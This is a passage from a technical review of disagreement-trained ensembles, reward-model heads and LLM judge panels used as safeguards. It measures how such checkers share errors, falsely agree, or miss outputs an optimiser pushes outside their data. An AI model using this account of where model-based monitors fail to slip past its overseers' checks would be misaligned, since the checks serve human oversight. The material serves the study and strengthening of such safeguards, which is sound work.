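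The CoinRun result is hard to build on because ACE is proprietary and the paper does not describe how ACE finds the candidates. The paper also includes no standard agent that received the same extra training in the new levels, so it does not show how much of the gain came from that training. It gives no score for an agent rewarded for collecting randomly placed coins, which leaves it unclear whether the ACE agent missed 28 per cent of the coins because the levels were hard or because its reward function was inaccurate. The experiment changed only the position of the coin, and changed it in the same way in the unlabelled levels as in the test levels.

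### Little work on reward models

Methods like DivDis could in principle work for reward models. Predicting which of two answers a person prefers is a choice between two classes, and a language model can easily produce unlabelled pairs of answers. But there appear to be few published attempts to train reward models to disagree on such pairs, including in 2025 and 2026. Fu and Xue review recent ensembles of reward models that use several heads, small adapters or specialised sub-networks, but mention none trained to disagree on unlabelled answers.

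*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) presents the closest method, HyRe, a method for adapting a reward model to individual users. HyRe adds 100 heads to a language model with 2 billion parameters, making it only 0.03 per cent larger. Each head's output includes that of a fixed random network, which helps keep the heads different. All the heads learn from the same human comparisons, and the training does not explicitly reward disagreement.

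A user then labels a few comparisons, and HyRe weights each head in proportion to e^(−number of mistakes). A head that makes three more mistakes than another gets about one-twentieth of its weight. With one to five labels, this improved accuracy by 20 per cent across 32 personalisation tasks.

Another of their experiments suggests that the heads covered only part of the range of human preferences. The equally weighted average of the heads agreed with human judgements of which answer was less harmful in 50.9 per cent of cases. Reweighting the heads raised this to 57.7 per cent, while a reward model fine-tuned on such judgements reached 73.3 per cent. The researchers note that reweighting cannot recover a preference that no combination of the heads can express. Heads trained to disagree might cover more preferences, but the researchers did not test this.

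### Keeping every head as a safeguard

In most of these experiments, the designer uses new labels to pick one classifier and discards the rest. An ensemble used as a safeguard instead keeps several heads, including ones that have learned the wrong rule, and compares them on every new input.

Training heads to disagree can produce many warnings. If two independent heads each pick either of two classes half the time, they disagree on half the unlabelled inputs. With three such heads, at least two disagree on three quarters of the inputs. A system that asks a person whenever the heads disagree would refer at least half of these inputs, though it would refer fewer if most of its cases were familiar.

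Combining the heads' scores has a different drawback. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) compares its method with a multi-head reward model that takes the lowest score from any head during training. If one head has learned that good answers are accurate and another that they are long, an answer has to be both accurate and long to score well. In CoinRun, averaging the two candidate rewards did better than the standard agent but worse than choosing the right candidate.

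The designer can use labels to remove heads that have learned the wrong rule. But if only one head remains, the designer has nothing to compare it with, and it may still treat two features as one because they always occurred together in the data so far. To keep comparison as a safeguard, the designer would have to train new heads that fit the added labels and disagree on fresh unlabelled inputs.

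Optimisation creates a further problem because it produces outputs unlike those in the unlabelled set. The penalties make the heads differ on that set but do not directly constrain their predictions on other inputs. An unlabelled set collected before training would probably contain few of the empty assurances that Rentschler and Roberts saw late in training, so the penalties would do little to make the heads differ on them.

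The D-BAT experiments give some idea of how well diversity carries over to other inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues compared unlabelled data from the same source as the test data with unlabelled data from elsewhere. The table gives the accuracy of the better of two models.

| Test | Ordinary training | D-BAT, same source | D-BAT, different source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and photograph | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
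| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Tumours in tissue samples | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

In the digit-and-photograph test, the unlabelled data from the different source paired digits with animals and other objects but never with the cars and trucks used in the test, and most of the gain disappeared. Much more of the gain remained in the other two tests.

The researchers also tested ensembles with every member kept. They trained four models to recognise five kinds of object, using five other kinds as unlabelled data, and then showed them pictures from a separate collection. Ordinary ensembles often gave an answer a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT ensemble's probabilities were below 0.7. On familiar objects, the D-BAT ensemble was 91.2 per cent accurate, against 92 per cent for ordinary ensembles. The lower confidence is encouraging for a safeguard because it extended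 to pictures from outside the unlabelled set. But the researchers did not select those pictures for a high score, as an optimiser would.

A designer could periodically add the optimiser's latest outputs to the unlabelled set and retrain the heads. This would encourage different heads to rely on features that no longer occur together after optimisation, such as a correct solution and a confident tone. None of these studies tested this, and between rounds of retraining an optimiser could still find new errors that the heads share.

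## How much of the space of possible rules can be covered

Pagliardini and colleagues describe the aim of diversification as an ensemble diverse enough to cover every rule that fits the labels. One member would then be close to the true rule, even if the designer knew nothing about the spurious features in the data. However, usually far too many rules fit the labels for an ensemble to cover. Members can also differ greatly from one another while all being far from the true rule. Small ensembles succeed when something other than diversity steers them towards plausible rules.

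### Counting the rules that fit

A large enough network can fit all the old examples and still give the new inputs any combination of labels. Benoit and colleagues point out that, with q possible labels and N new inputs, q^N different labellings of the new inputs are therefore consistent with the data. With two labels, 20 new photographs allow about a million labellings, and 300 allow about 2 × 10^90.

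Lee and colleagues treat two rules as the same if they give the same answers on the unlabelled data. This reduces an infinite set of rules to a finite one, but the finite set still contains q^N rules.

The number of members needed is still too large if one only has to be nearly right. Suppose the designer wants a guarantee that at least one member labels at least 90 of 100 new inputs correctly. With two possible labels, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 ways to label the inputs, and each member is within ten mistakes of about 1.9 × 10^13 of them. Covering them all would take at least 6.5 × 10^16 members.

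### Many different rules, all at chance

Benoit and colleagues prove that a modest number of members can be far too few, even if they are very different from one another. With two labels and N new inputs, there can be 2N − 1 hypotheses that all fit the old data, where any two of them agree on at most half the new inputs and each is right on at most half.

The proof uses a Hadamard matrix, a square array of plus and minus signs in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. For four inputs, the matrix has four rows. These rows and their negatives give eight ways of labelling the inputs. Suppose the true labels are ++++.

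| Row | Matches with the truth | Negative of the row | Matches with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ++++ | 4 (the truth itself) | −−−− | 0 |
| +−+− | 2 | −+−+ | 2 |
| ++−− | 2 | −−++ | 2 |
| +−−+ | 2 | −++− | 2 |

Any two of the eight patterns match on two inputs, or on none if one is the negative of the other. The seven false patterns are therefore as diverse as the theorem requires. Yet someone who knew the true labels and picked the best of the seven would get only two inputs right.

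The same construction works for any true labels. If they were ++−+, reversing the third sign in all eight patterns would turn ++++ into ++−+. This doesn't change where any two patterns match, so the diversity is the same.

The theorem requires that an N × N Hadamard matrix exist, a condition that Benoit and colleagues do not state. Such a matrix can exist only if N is 1, 2 or a multiple of 4. For N = 3, the theorem as stated gives five false hypotheses, but at most three can differ enough from the truth and from one another.

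This gap makes little practical difference, because a slightly looser requirement allows far more false hypotheses. The chance that two random labellings of 10,000 inputs match on more than 55 per cent of them is below e^(−50). So there are sets of more than 70 billion labellings in which no two match on more than 55 per cent. Whichever of these is the truth, each of the others is at most 55 per cent accurate.

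The result extends to more than two labels if the number of labels, q, is prime and the number of inputs, N, is a power of q. There can then be qN − 1 hypotheses that are each right on at most 1/q of the inputs. For example, with three labels and nine inputs, there can be 26 hypotheses that are each right on at most three inputs.

These results show that such bad ensembles exist, but training may not produce one. D-BAT and DivDis often find a good rule with only two members, which would be very unlikely if they chose at random among all the labellings that fit. Benoit and colleagues conclude that the learning algorithm must favour rules that generalise. They also found that the members these methods produce are both diverse and easy for the network to learn.

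### What determines whether two members are enough

If success depends largely on the network's preferences, it should vary with the choice of network and with the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues tested both. They assumed in every experiment that the designer would pick the best member, so the failures below are due to the members themselves, not the choice between them.

The spurious ratio of unlabelled data is the share of inputs on which the spurious rule and the true rule give the same answer. At a ratio of 0, the spurious rule is always wrong, and at 0.5 it is right half the time. At 1 it is always right, so the unlabelled data can't be used to tell the two rules apart.

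On the digit-and-photograph images, D-BAT was most accurate at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5, as in the square example. Moving away from the best ratio lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, and both methods fell to chance as the ratio approached 1. Neither adding members nor changing the strength of the diversity penalty made up for the wrong ratio.

The effect was much smaller on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. The task was to recognise hair colour when gender predicted it perfectly in the training data. This test used a version of DivDis that trained its heads one at a time.

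| Spurious ratio | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method again did best at its own ratio, but changing the ratio between 0 and 0.5 changed its accuracy by less than two points, so a mismatched ratio does not cause a 30-point loss on every dataset. The larger risk with these face images was unlabelled data in which the two features always agreed.

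The designer usually cannot calculate the spurious ratio, because that requires the true labels. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating it and combining the two penalties accordingly. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025), Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues instead train concepts that fit the labels but disagree on only a subset of the new inputs. This suits a collection in which most cows still stand on grass and only a few in deserts.

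The choice of network mattered too. On Waterbirds and Office-Home, replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. No combination was best on both datasets. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, did not reliably predict which would work.

Adding members did not close this gap. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT's best member had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1 per cent whether there were two, three, four or five members. D-BAT leaves its earlier models unchanged when it adds another, so the constant score means that none of the later ones beat the best of the first two. DivDis scored 49.4, 51.7, 49.6 and 48.4 per cent, which is no clear trend given the variation between runs. Its performance fell with 64 heads.

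In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues reversed which architecture succeeded by changing only the unlabelled data. They used D-BAT to train two networks to sort small photographs into two groups of object types. One was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which isn't designed specifically for images, and the other was ResNet18, which is. The researchers chose two spurious labellings that matched the true labels on every training image, one that the MLP learned more easily and one that ResNet18 learned more easily.

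| Unlabelled images | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's preferred labelling is always wrong, and ResNet18's is right half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet18's preferred labelling is always wrong, and the MLP's is right half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT's first model learns the labelling its architecture is biased towards, and the second is trained to disagree with the first on the unlabelled images. If the first model is always wrong on those images, the second learns the true labels. The second does little better than chance if the first is right half the time, because the opposite labels are then also right half the time. A designer who tested architectures on only one set of unlabelled images could therefore pick one that fails on the next set.

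### Goals that no member can express

In those experiments, the networks could at least have learned the true rule. But a person may want something that no member can express, and adding more members of the same kind will not help. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies whether a robot can notice when this happens.

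Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot tried to infer what they cared about, but it could consider only efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. Its hypotheses were 19 ways of weighting these three things.

For each hypothesis, the robot assumed that the probability of a movement was proportional to

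e^(−β × cost),

where the cost is how bad the movement is according to that hypothesis. A high β means that the person follows the hypothesis closely, and a β near zero means that the movements look random. The robot estimated β along with the weights. If even the best hypothesis needed a low β, the robot took this as a sign that the person wanted something it could not represent.

When people tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct weights. The researchers then asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal the robot had no way to represent. As hoped, the robot's belief spread evenly over all the hypotheses at the lowest levels of β.

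The warning failed when the person started from a different position. Some of the movements that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and from these the robot became confident that the laptop was what mattered. Other demonstrations in the same arrangement passed close to the laptop, and all 12 together left the robot's confidence fairly low. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes a similar failure in classifiers. A model that has learned a spurious feature also bases its uncertainty on that feature, so it can be confident when it is wrong.

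The method can also raise a false alarm. The robot's formula included closeness to the table, but it favoured bringing the cup down to the tabletop at once, whereas people lowered it gradually. After one such demonstration, the robot's estimate of what the person wanted was uncertain. It needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the right weights.

Bobu and colleagues warn that a missing goal becomes harder to detect as the set of hypotheses becomes richer, because some wrong hypothesis will explain almost any small set of demonstrations. This offsets the benefit of a richer set, which is more likely to contain the true goal. A poor fit was often obvious with 19 hypotheses, but a large neural network can fit almost anything, so its designer needs many varied demonstrations to detect one.

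### Goals that behaviour cannot tell apart

Some goals remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data and models that can express all of them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. The observer wants to infer the person's reward function R, which gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. To do so, the observer also has to know the person's planner, the process that turns those values into actions.

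Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour if the observer may choose the planner freely. For example, a planner could produce the person's actual actions whatever the reward function is. Perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.

Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. Someone who drinks tea every morning may like tea and choose well, or may hate tea and reliably choose whatever they like least. The second explanation reverses both the reward function and the planner, which takes only a few extra symbols. An even simpler explanation is that the person wants nothing and acts by rote. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. That length depends on the programming language, so they argue their case only for reasonable languages.

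An ensemble that contained both R and −R would be useless. Its mean score would be zero for every action. Its minimum score would be −|R|, so a cautious system would choose the action the person felt least strongly about, whether for or against.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the designer has to add what they call normative assumptions, such as that people usually choose what they prefer, which no observation of behaviour can supply. They note that people often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally, which suggests that they already share such assumptions. Training reward models on comparisons also relies on one, that the answer a labeller picks is probably the better one. If labellers consistently depart from that assumption, all the members will be wrong about their preferences in the same way.

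In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) assume that the planner is known and work out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data of various kinds. Much of the remaining uncertainty is harmless if the designer only wants the best behaviour in the environment where the data came from, because the same actions are usually optimal there under all the remaining reward functions.

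The uncertainty can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose pressing a button leads to outcome A half the time and outcome B otherwise, and both are worth 1. Demonstrations reveal only the average value of pressing the button. A reward function that gives A a value of 11 and B a value of −9 has the same average, so it predicts the same behaviour. If the button later leads only to A, the first function values pressing it at 1 and the second at 11. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, a reward function can fit the old demonstrations perfectly and still assign any expected value to each action whose consequences have changed.

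Comparisons can reveal more about the reward than demonstrations. A person who compared A with B directly would reveal that they are equally good. With unlimited comparisons of short sequences of events, the only rewards left undetermined are those for events that could not happen in the original environment. This result assumes that people's error rate follows a known formula based on how close two options are in value. The frequency of mistakes then shows how strongly people prefer one option to another, whereas perfect comparisons would show only the order. Real labellers are unlikely to follow the formula exactly, and Skalse and colleagues leave that case to future work.

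They also prove that combining two sources of data reduces the uncertainty if each can rule out something the other cannot. Most of the sources they studied leave similar kinds of uncertainty within one environment, but they suggest that data from several environments could reduce it.

### The cost of covering more rules

If a designer could include every rule that fits the data, the set would contain the true rule and the unanimity guarantee would hold. But the system could almost never act.

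The full set of rules that fit the training labels disagrees about every new input. For a new photograph that clearly shows a tank, one rule that fits is "tank if the photograph has a tank in it", and another is "tank if the photograph has a tank in it, except in this photograph". If the rules give scores instead of labels, those that fit could give a new output any score, so the spread would have no limit. A disagreement penalty would then reject every output that people had not already labelled.

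Disagreement makes an ensemble decline many inputs long before its set of rules is complete. Two independent heads that each pick either class half the time disagree on half the inputs, and ten would all agree on only one input in 512. Members of a real ensemble are less independent and agree more often. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) calls methods based on disagreement "defensive". Their caution lets them match the best available rule on every input they answer, but it also makes them decline more inputs.

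To get a useful system, the designer has to leave out rules such as the one with the exception for a single photograph. That rule fits the labels perfectly, so the designer's only reason to leave it out is that it seems implausible. The designer can get the same effect by giving implausible rules a small weight and ignoring disagreement that carries little weight.

Designers seldom write these judgements down, but they make them when they choose an architecture, a pretrained model and a set of unlabelled inputs. Agreement among the members is informative only to the extent that those choices keep the true rule, or something close to it, among the rules the members represent. Benoit and colleagues therefore suggest that future methods could give each hypothesis a different architecture and pretraining, so that one poor choice does not affect them all.

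### Whether natural tasks have only a few plausible rules

Defenders of small ensembles can reply that the count of q^N labellings is irrelevant because nearly all of them are noise that no network would learn. A photograph of a cow has an animal, a background and perhaps a few other features that could explain its label, so a small ensemble might cover them.

Lee and colleagues got large gains from two heads, which seems to support this. But most of those gains were on datasets built around a single known spurious feature, where two heads were enough by design.

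Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *Task Discovery*. They looked for ways to divide the photographs in CIFAR-10 into two groups that a network could learn consistently. To measure consistency, they trained two networks from different starting points on the same labels and counted how often the two gave the same answer on new photographs. This agreement score was about 85 per cent when the labels came from human categories, such as a division of the ten object types into two sets of five, and close to 50 per cent, or chance, when the labels were random. This supports the reply, because it means that networks can consistently learn only a small fraction of all possible labellings.

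The researchers then searched for other labellings with high scores and found 32 that networks learned about as consistently as the human ones. These were almost unrelated to one another, since two of them typically matched on about half the photographs. Most were unlike any division people would make, though some seemed to follow colour, such as blue sky or water against orange.

A person would overlook many such rules. For example, Atanov and colleagues describe labelling images by how green one particular pixel is. A person looking at the two groups of images would probably see no pattern. Two networks trained on these labels agreed on about 98 per cent of new images, and a network was right on 96 per cent. Its accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced all the other pixels with noise.

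Ordinary labels rule out most of these alternatives. A labelling unrelated to the true one has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching it on ten randomly chosen images. The alternatives matter when the way the data were collected makes them match the true labels, as when every photograph of a cow was taken in a field.

Atanov and colleagues created such matches on purpose by choosing which images went into the training set and which into the test set, without changing any images or labels. The table compares the resulting test accuracy with that of a random split.

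| Task | Random split | Split chosen to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten types of object | 78% | 41% |
| CelebA, blond hair or not | 94% | 42% |
| ImageNet | 59% | 29% |

When two labellings matched on all the training images, the network tended to learn the one with the higher agreement score. As with simplicity bias, retraining with a new seed is unlikely to change that tendency.

Such misleading collections might be rare outside the laboratory. Many researchers have inferred that harmful spurious features are uncommon because models that do better on familiar data often also do better on new kinds of data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) finds that this pattern often appears only because researchers average over many different kinds of test example. Within widely used benchmarks, the paper identifies coherent groups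 of examples for which the pattern does not hold.

The reply is therefore right that the plausible rules are far fewer than q^N, but the evidence does not support a number as small as two or five. A designer can reduce the number by collecting data in which features vary separately. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies data from several environments, such as hospitals or farms. If the spurious feature relates to the label in the same way in all of them, even unlimited data may not reveal which features are reliable. The analysis predicts that a few very different environments can be more informative than many similar ones, so photographs of cows in one desert may be more useful than photographs of cows in another hundred green fields.

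## Testing whether the members share errors

A designer who has built a varied ensemble still needs to check whether its members make the same mistakes. The test needs information from outside the ensemble, such as labels, a logical relation between two claims, or a separate measurement of quality. Comparing the members' scores is not enough, however many members or outputs there are.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

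Afrin and Shihab prove this in a few lines. Write member j's score for an output x as true quality plus that member's error:

r_j(x) = q(x) + e_j(x).

Now take any function h(x), add it to the quality and subtract it from every member's error:

r_j(x) = [q(x) + h(x)] + [e_j(x) − h(x)].

The two h terms cancel, so every score stays the same, and so does anything a designer could calculate from the scores, including their mean and spread. (The proof requires h to average zero over the outputs.)

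Suppose h is a bonus for length. Long answers may really be better, in which case the members score them correctly. Or length may add nothing, and every member overrates it by the same amount. The scores are identical in both cases, so no statistic based on them can distinguish the two.

The proof no longer applies if a designer adds an outside measurement or an assumption about how the errors arise. A common assumption is that the members err independently once the correct answer is fixed. The Dawid-Skene method (1979) uses it to estimate each member's accuracy from the votes alone. But when members share errors, the assumption fails and the method counts their shared mistakes as correct answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used it to estimate a ceiling on how often two models would accept the same false claim about a film review.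 The true rate was above the ceiling for 51 of 78 pairs of models.

Agreement can still be weak evidence in practice. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers per question from three older OpenAI models. The majority answer was more likely to be correct when a model's answers agreed more, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59. The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time on 77 per cent of a set of difficult science questions. That answer was wrong on 48 per cent of those high-agreement questions.

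### The effective number of members

The first test to run measures how much independent information the ensemble contains. It needs a labelled sample. The designer records each member's errors, calculates the correlation between the errors of each pair of members, and averages these correlations to get ρ. The effective number of members is then

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

where J is the actual number. If all the members' errors have the same variance σ², the error of their mean has variance σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J. The effective number is how many independent members would give the same variance.

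Four members with ρ = 0.6 are equivalent to 4/2.8, or 1.43, independent members. Adding members with the same correlation raises this number toward 1/ρ but never above it, which gives the earlier limit of 1.67.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) ran this test on nine language models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent models. Adding more similar models would raise this to at most about 2.6. By the same measure, ten people were worth about 5.8.

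The majority vote was right on 72 per cent of the pairs. Kohli calculated that it would have been right on about 94 per cent if the models had kept the same individual error patterns but erred independently. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1 per cent. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02 per cent of unanimous answers would have been wrong.

Several obvious remedies did not help. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the effective number to 1.94, and keeping only the best model from each family lowered it to 1.93. The three pairs of models with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. Some of the correlation may come from ambiguous sentences, for which the most common label is debatable. But on the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed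 on the label, the effective number was still only 2.67.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) makes a simpler comparison between language models and another kind of automated judge. The two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels, which suggests that they share errors, though disagreement among the human raters could also contribute to this pattern.

The effective number does not measure accuracy. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared panels of judges on 400 pairs of answers where the better one was known. The small models in the table had roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. The six strong ones were GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three Gemini models.

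| Panel | Average accuracy of members | ρ | Effective number | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All six strong models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Six strong and five small | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The strong models made fewer errors but shared more of them. Adding the small models doubled the effective number, because they tended to make errors on different pairs of answers. Yet the three models with an effective number of 1.41 had the most accurate majority. Choosing members by effective number alone would have led to the less accurate panel of eleven.

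### When all the members fail together

The average correlation also doesn't determine how often every member is wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this for any group of three or more models.

The correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often three models all fail together. Suppose that on each question either no model is wrong or exactly two are, and the four possible outcomes are equally likely. Each model is then wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, so their errors have zero correlation. Now suppose that on each question either exactly one model is wrong or all three are, again with four equally likely outcomes. The error rates and correlations are the same, but all three models now fail together on a quarter of the questions, which never happens in the first case.

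In practice, joint failure more likely comes from a small set of questions that every model gets wrong. Suppose these make up 5 per cent of all questions, and each model errs independently on 10 per cent of the rest. The errors of any two models then have a correlation of only 0.31. Two models both fail on 6.0 per cent of questions and ten all fail on 5.0 per cent, so adding models hardly helps. Chen proves that a standard estimate of joint failure based on the correlation would instead fall towards zero as the ensemble grew.

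To see how large the gap is for real models, Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, while the estimate from pairwise correlations was 2.1 per cent. The estimate was accurate for two models and became worse as the number of models grew.

A designer can measure joint failure directly by labelling a random sample and counting the cases where every member is wrong. If there are none among n cases, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is

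1 − 0.025^(1/n).

Chen found no joint failures among 52 models on 130 multiple-choice science questions, which puts the upper limit on the joint failure rate at about 3 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 370 labelled cases without a joint failure.

A multiple-choice test can hide a gap in knowledge that all the models share, because with four options and dozens of models, at least one model will often guess correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the science questions, every model failed the same 10.

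The joint failure rate is an upper limit on the errors that a safeguard based on agreement will miss, because models that are all wrong may still give different answers. In Kohli's experiment, all nine models were wrong on 51 pairs of sentences but gave the same wrong answer on only 29 of them.

Errors shared by only some members can be hard to see in the average correlation. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a smaller group of judges, the average correlation can fall even as the majority vote becomes less reliable. It helps to look at each pair's correlation too.

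### False agreement between two models

Many safeguards use just two models, one to check the other. Gorbett and colleagues define false agreement as both models accepting the same false claim. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the rate for independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. With error rates of 10 and 5 per cent and ρ = 0.3, both models accept about 2.5 per cent of false claims, compared with 0.5 per cent if their errors were independent. The maximum is 5 per cent, reached when the weaker model makes every error that the better one makes.

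With a correlation of 0.3, the weaker model is also wrong on about half of the cases that the better model gets wrong. The correlation cannot exceed 0.69 here, because the models make different numbers of errors. Halving the correlation would lower false agreement to 1.5 per cent, and halving both error rates would lower it to 1.1 per cent.

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement among 15 models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They used five datasets, which covered short factual statements, popular misconceptions, questions about a passage, inferences from one text to another, and the sentiment of film reviews. This gave 498 combinations of two models and a dataset.

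The researchers read each model's verdict from its output, the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true. They also read it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true claims from false ones using the model's internal activations. They tried a mass-mean probe, which uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe, which uses logistic regression.

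After the researchers adjusted the outputs to accept as many claims as the mass-mean probes did, pairs of outputs wrongly agreed on 13.3 per cent of false claims, compared with 9.1 per cent for pairs of probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate. Correlation between errors added almost as much false agreement for the probes (3.7 percentage points) as for the outputs (4.0). Disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40 per cent of the better probe's errors.

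### Contradictions as evidence without labels

Measuring false agreement requires labels, but Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to get a lower limit on it without them. They show each model two claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they have made the same error, and the designer can tell without knowing which claim is true. They call the share of claim pairs on which this happens the consistency floor.

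Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. The rate of false agreement is then 10 per cent. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6 per cent.

This is consistent with the proof by Afrin and Shihab, because the designer adds the outside fact that exactly one claim in each pair is true. The floor still misses some errors. Suppose "larger" is false, but both models accept it and reject "smaller". Their answers are consistent, and would be the same if "larger" were true. Gorbett and colleagues call this error a shared flip and prove that unlabelled verdicts are not enough to determine how often it occurs.

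The table gives the percentage of false agreements that the floor detected. The fifth dataset, on misconceptions, has no suitable pairs of claims.

| Verdict read from | Facts | Passages | Inference | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, unadjusted | 98 | 74 | 71 | 85 |
| Outputs, adjusted to accept as many claims as the probes | 78 | 33 | 30 | 45 |
| Mass-mean probes trained on one claim per pair | 81 | 20 | 46 | 32 |
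| Mass-mean probes trained on both claims | 77 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

The unadjusted outputs look best partly because the models tended to answer "Yes" to everything, which produces many contradictions. Training the probes on both claims made their answers on the passages more consistent. The floor then detected only 5 per cent of the false agreements on the passages, and 73 per cent of those false agreements were shared flips. A floor near zero can therefore mean either that two models share few errors or that they are consistently wrong together.

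The floor can still reveal a serious problem before anyone labels the data. On the passages, inferences and reviews, between 8 and 37 per cent of the claims that two models' adjusted outputs both accepted were false, and the floor was between 2 and 11 per cent. But the designer needs well-formed pairs, because if both claims in a pair are true, two models that correctly accept them will appear to share an error.

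### The small benefit of pairing model families

Gorbett and colleagues also tested the common advice to use a checker from a different model family.

| Measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

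Using different families lowered the correlation but hardly changed false agreement, partly because correlation accounts for only about half of it. The rest depends on accuracy.

The comparison was also slightly unfair to mixed pairs because two of the five families had only one model each. Those two models appeared only in mixed pairs and were less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4 per cent for both kinds of pair. With mass-mean probes the rates still differed, at 9.8 and 8.9 per cent, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared only models of similar size.

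False agreement ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across combinations of two models and a dataset. A designer therefore learns much more by measuring it for the two models they plan to use than by checking whether the models come from different families.

### When the anchor has errors of its own

An anchor is a measurement of true quality that comes from outside the ensemble, such as a human label or an exact check. The tests above treat labels as correct, but anchors for open-ended outputs usually have errors too.

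Suppose the anchor gives q + η, where η is its error. A designer who subtracts this from member j's score gets e_j − η instead of e_j. The same −η appears in every member's measured error, so noise in the anchor looks exactly like a shared error, as Afrin and Shihab point out. The noise does not affect how much the members disagree.

Error in the anchor can make the members' errors look much more correlated than they are. Four members whose errors have variance 1 and correlation 0.5 have an effective number of 1.6. If the anchor's error also has variance 1 and is independent of theirs, the measured correlation rises to 0.75 and the effective number appears to fall to 1.23.

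Wrong labels can also make independent errors look correlated when the judgements are yes-or-no. Suppose two judges err independently on 3 per cent of examples, and 5 per cent of the labels are wrong. Measured against those labels, each judge appears to be 92 per cent accurate, and their errors appear to have a correlation of 0.59. Hossain and colleagues found similar figures for GPT, Claude and Grok, 92 per cent and 0.56, so mislabelled examples could explain much of that correlation. The researchers tested the effect of wrong labels, but on the small models, where flipping up to 10 per cent of the labels raised the average correlation only from 0.21 to 0.23. Wrong labels affect the correlation less when judges already make many errors of their own.

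Afrin and Shihab show that a second anchor can correct the problem. The designer measures the ensemble's error against each anchor separately and takes the covariance of the two results:

Cov(e − η₁, e − η₂) = Var(e),

where e is the error of the ensemble's mean score. The anchors' errors drop out if they are independent of each other and of e. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, adding anchor noise with variance 1 raised the one-anchor estimate to 1.626, while the two-anchor estimate was 0.623.

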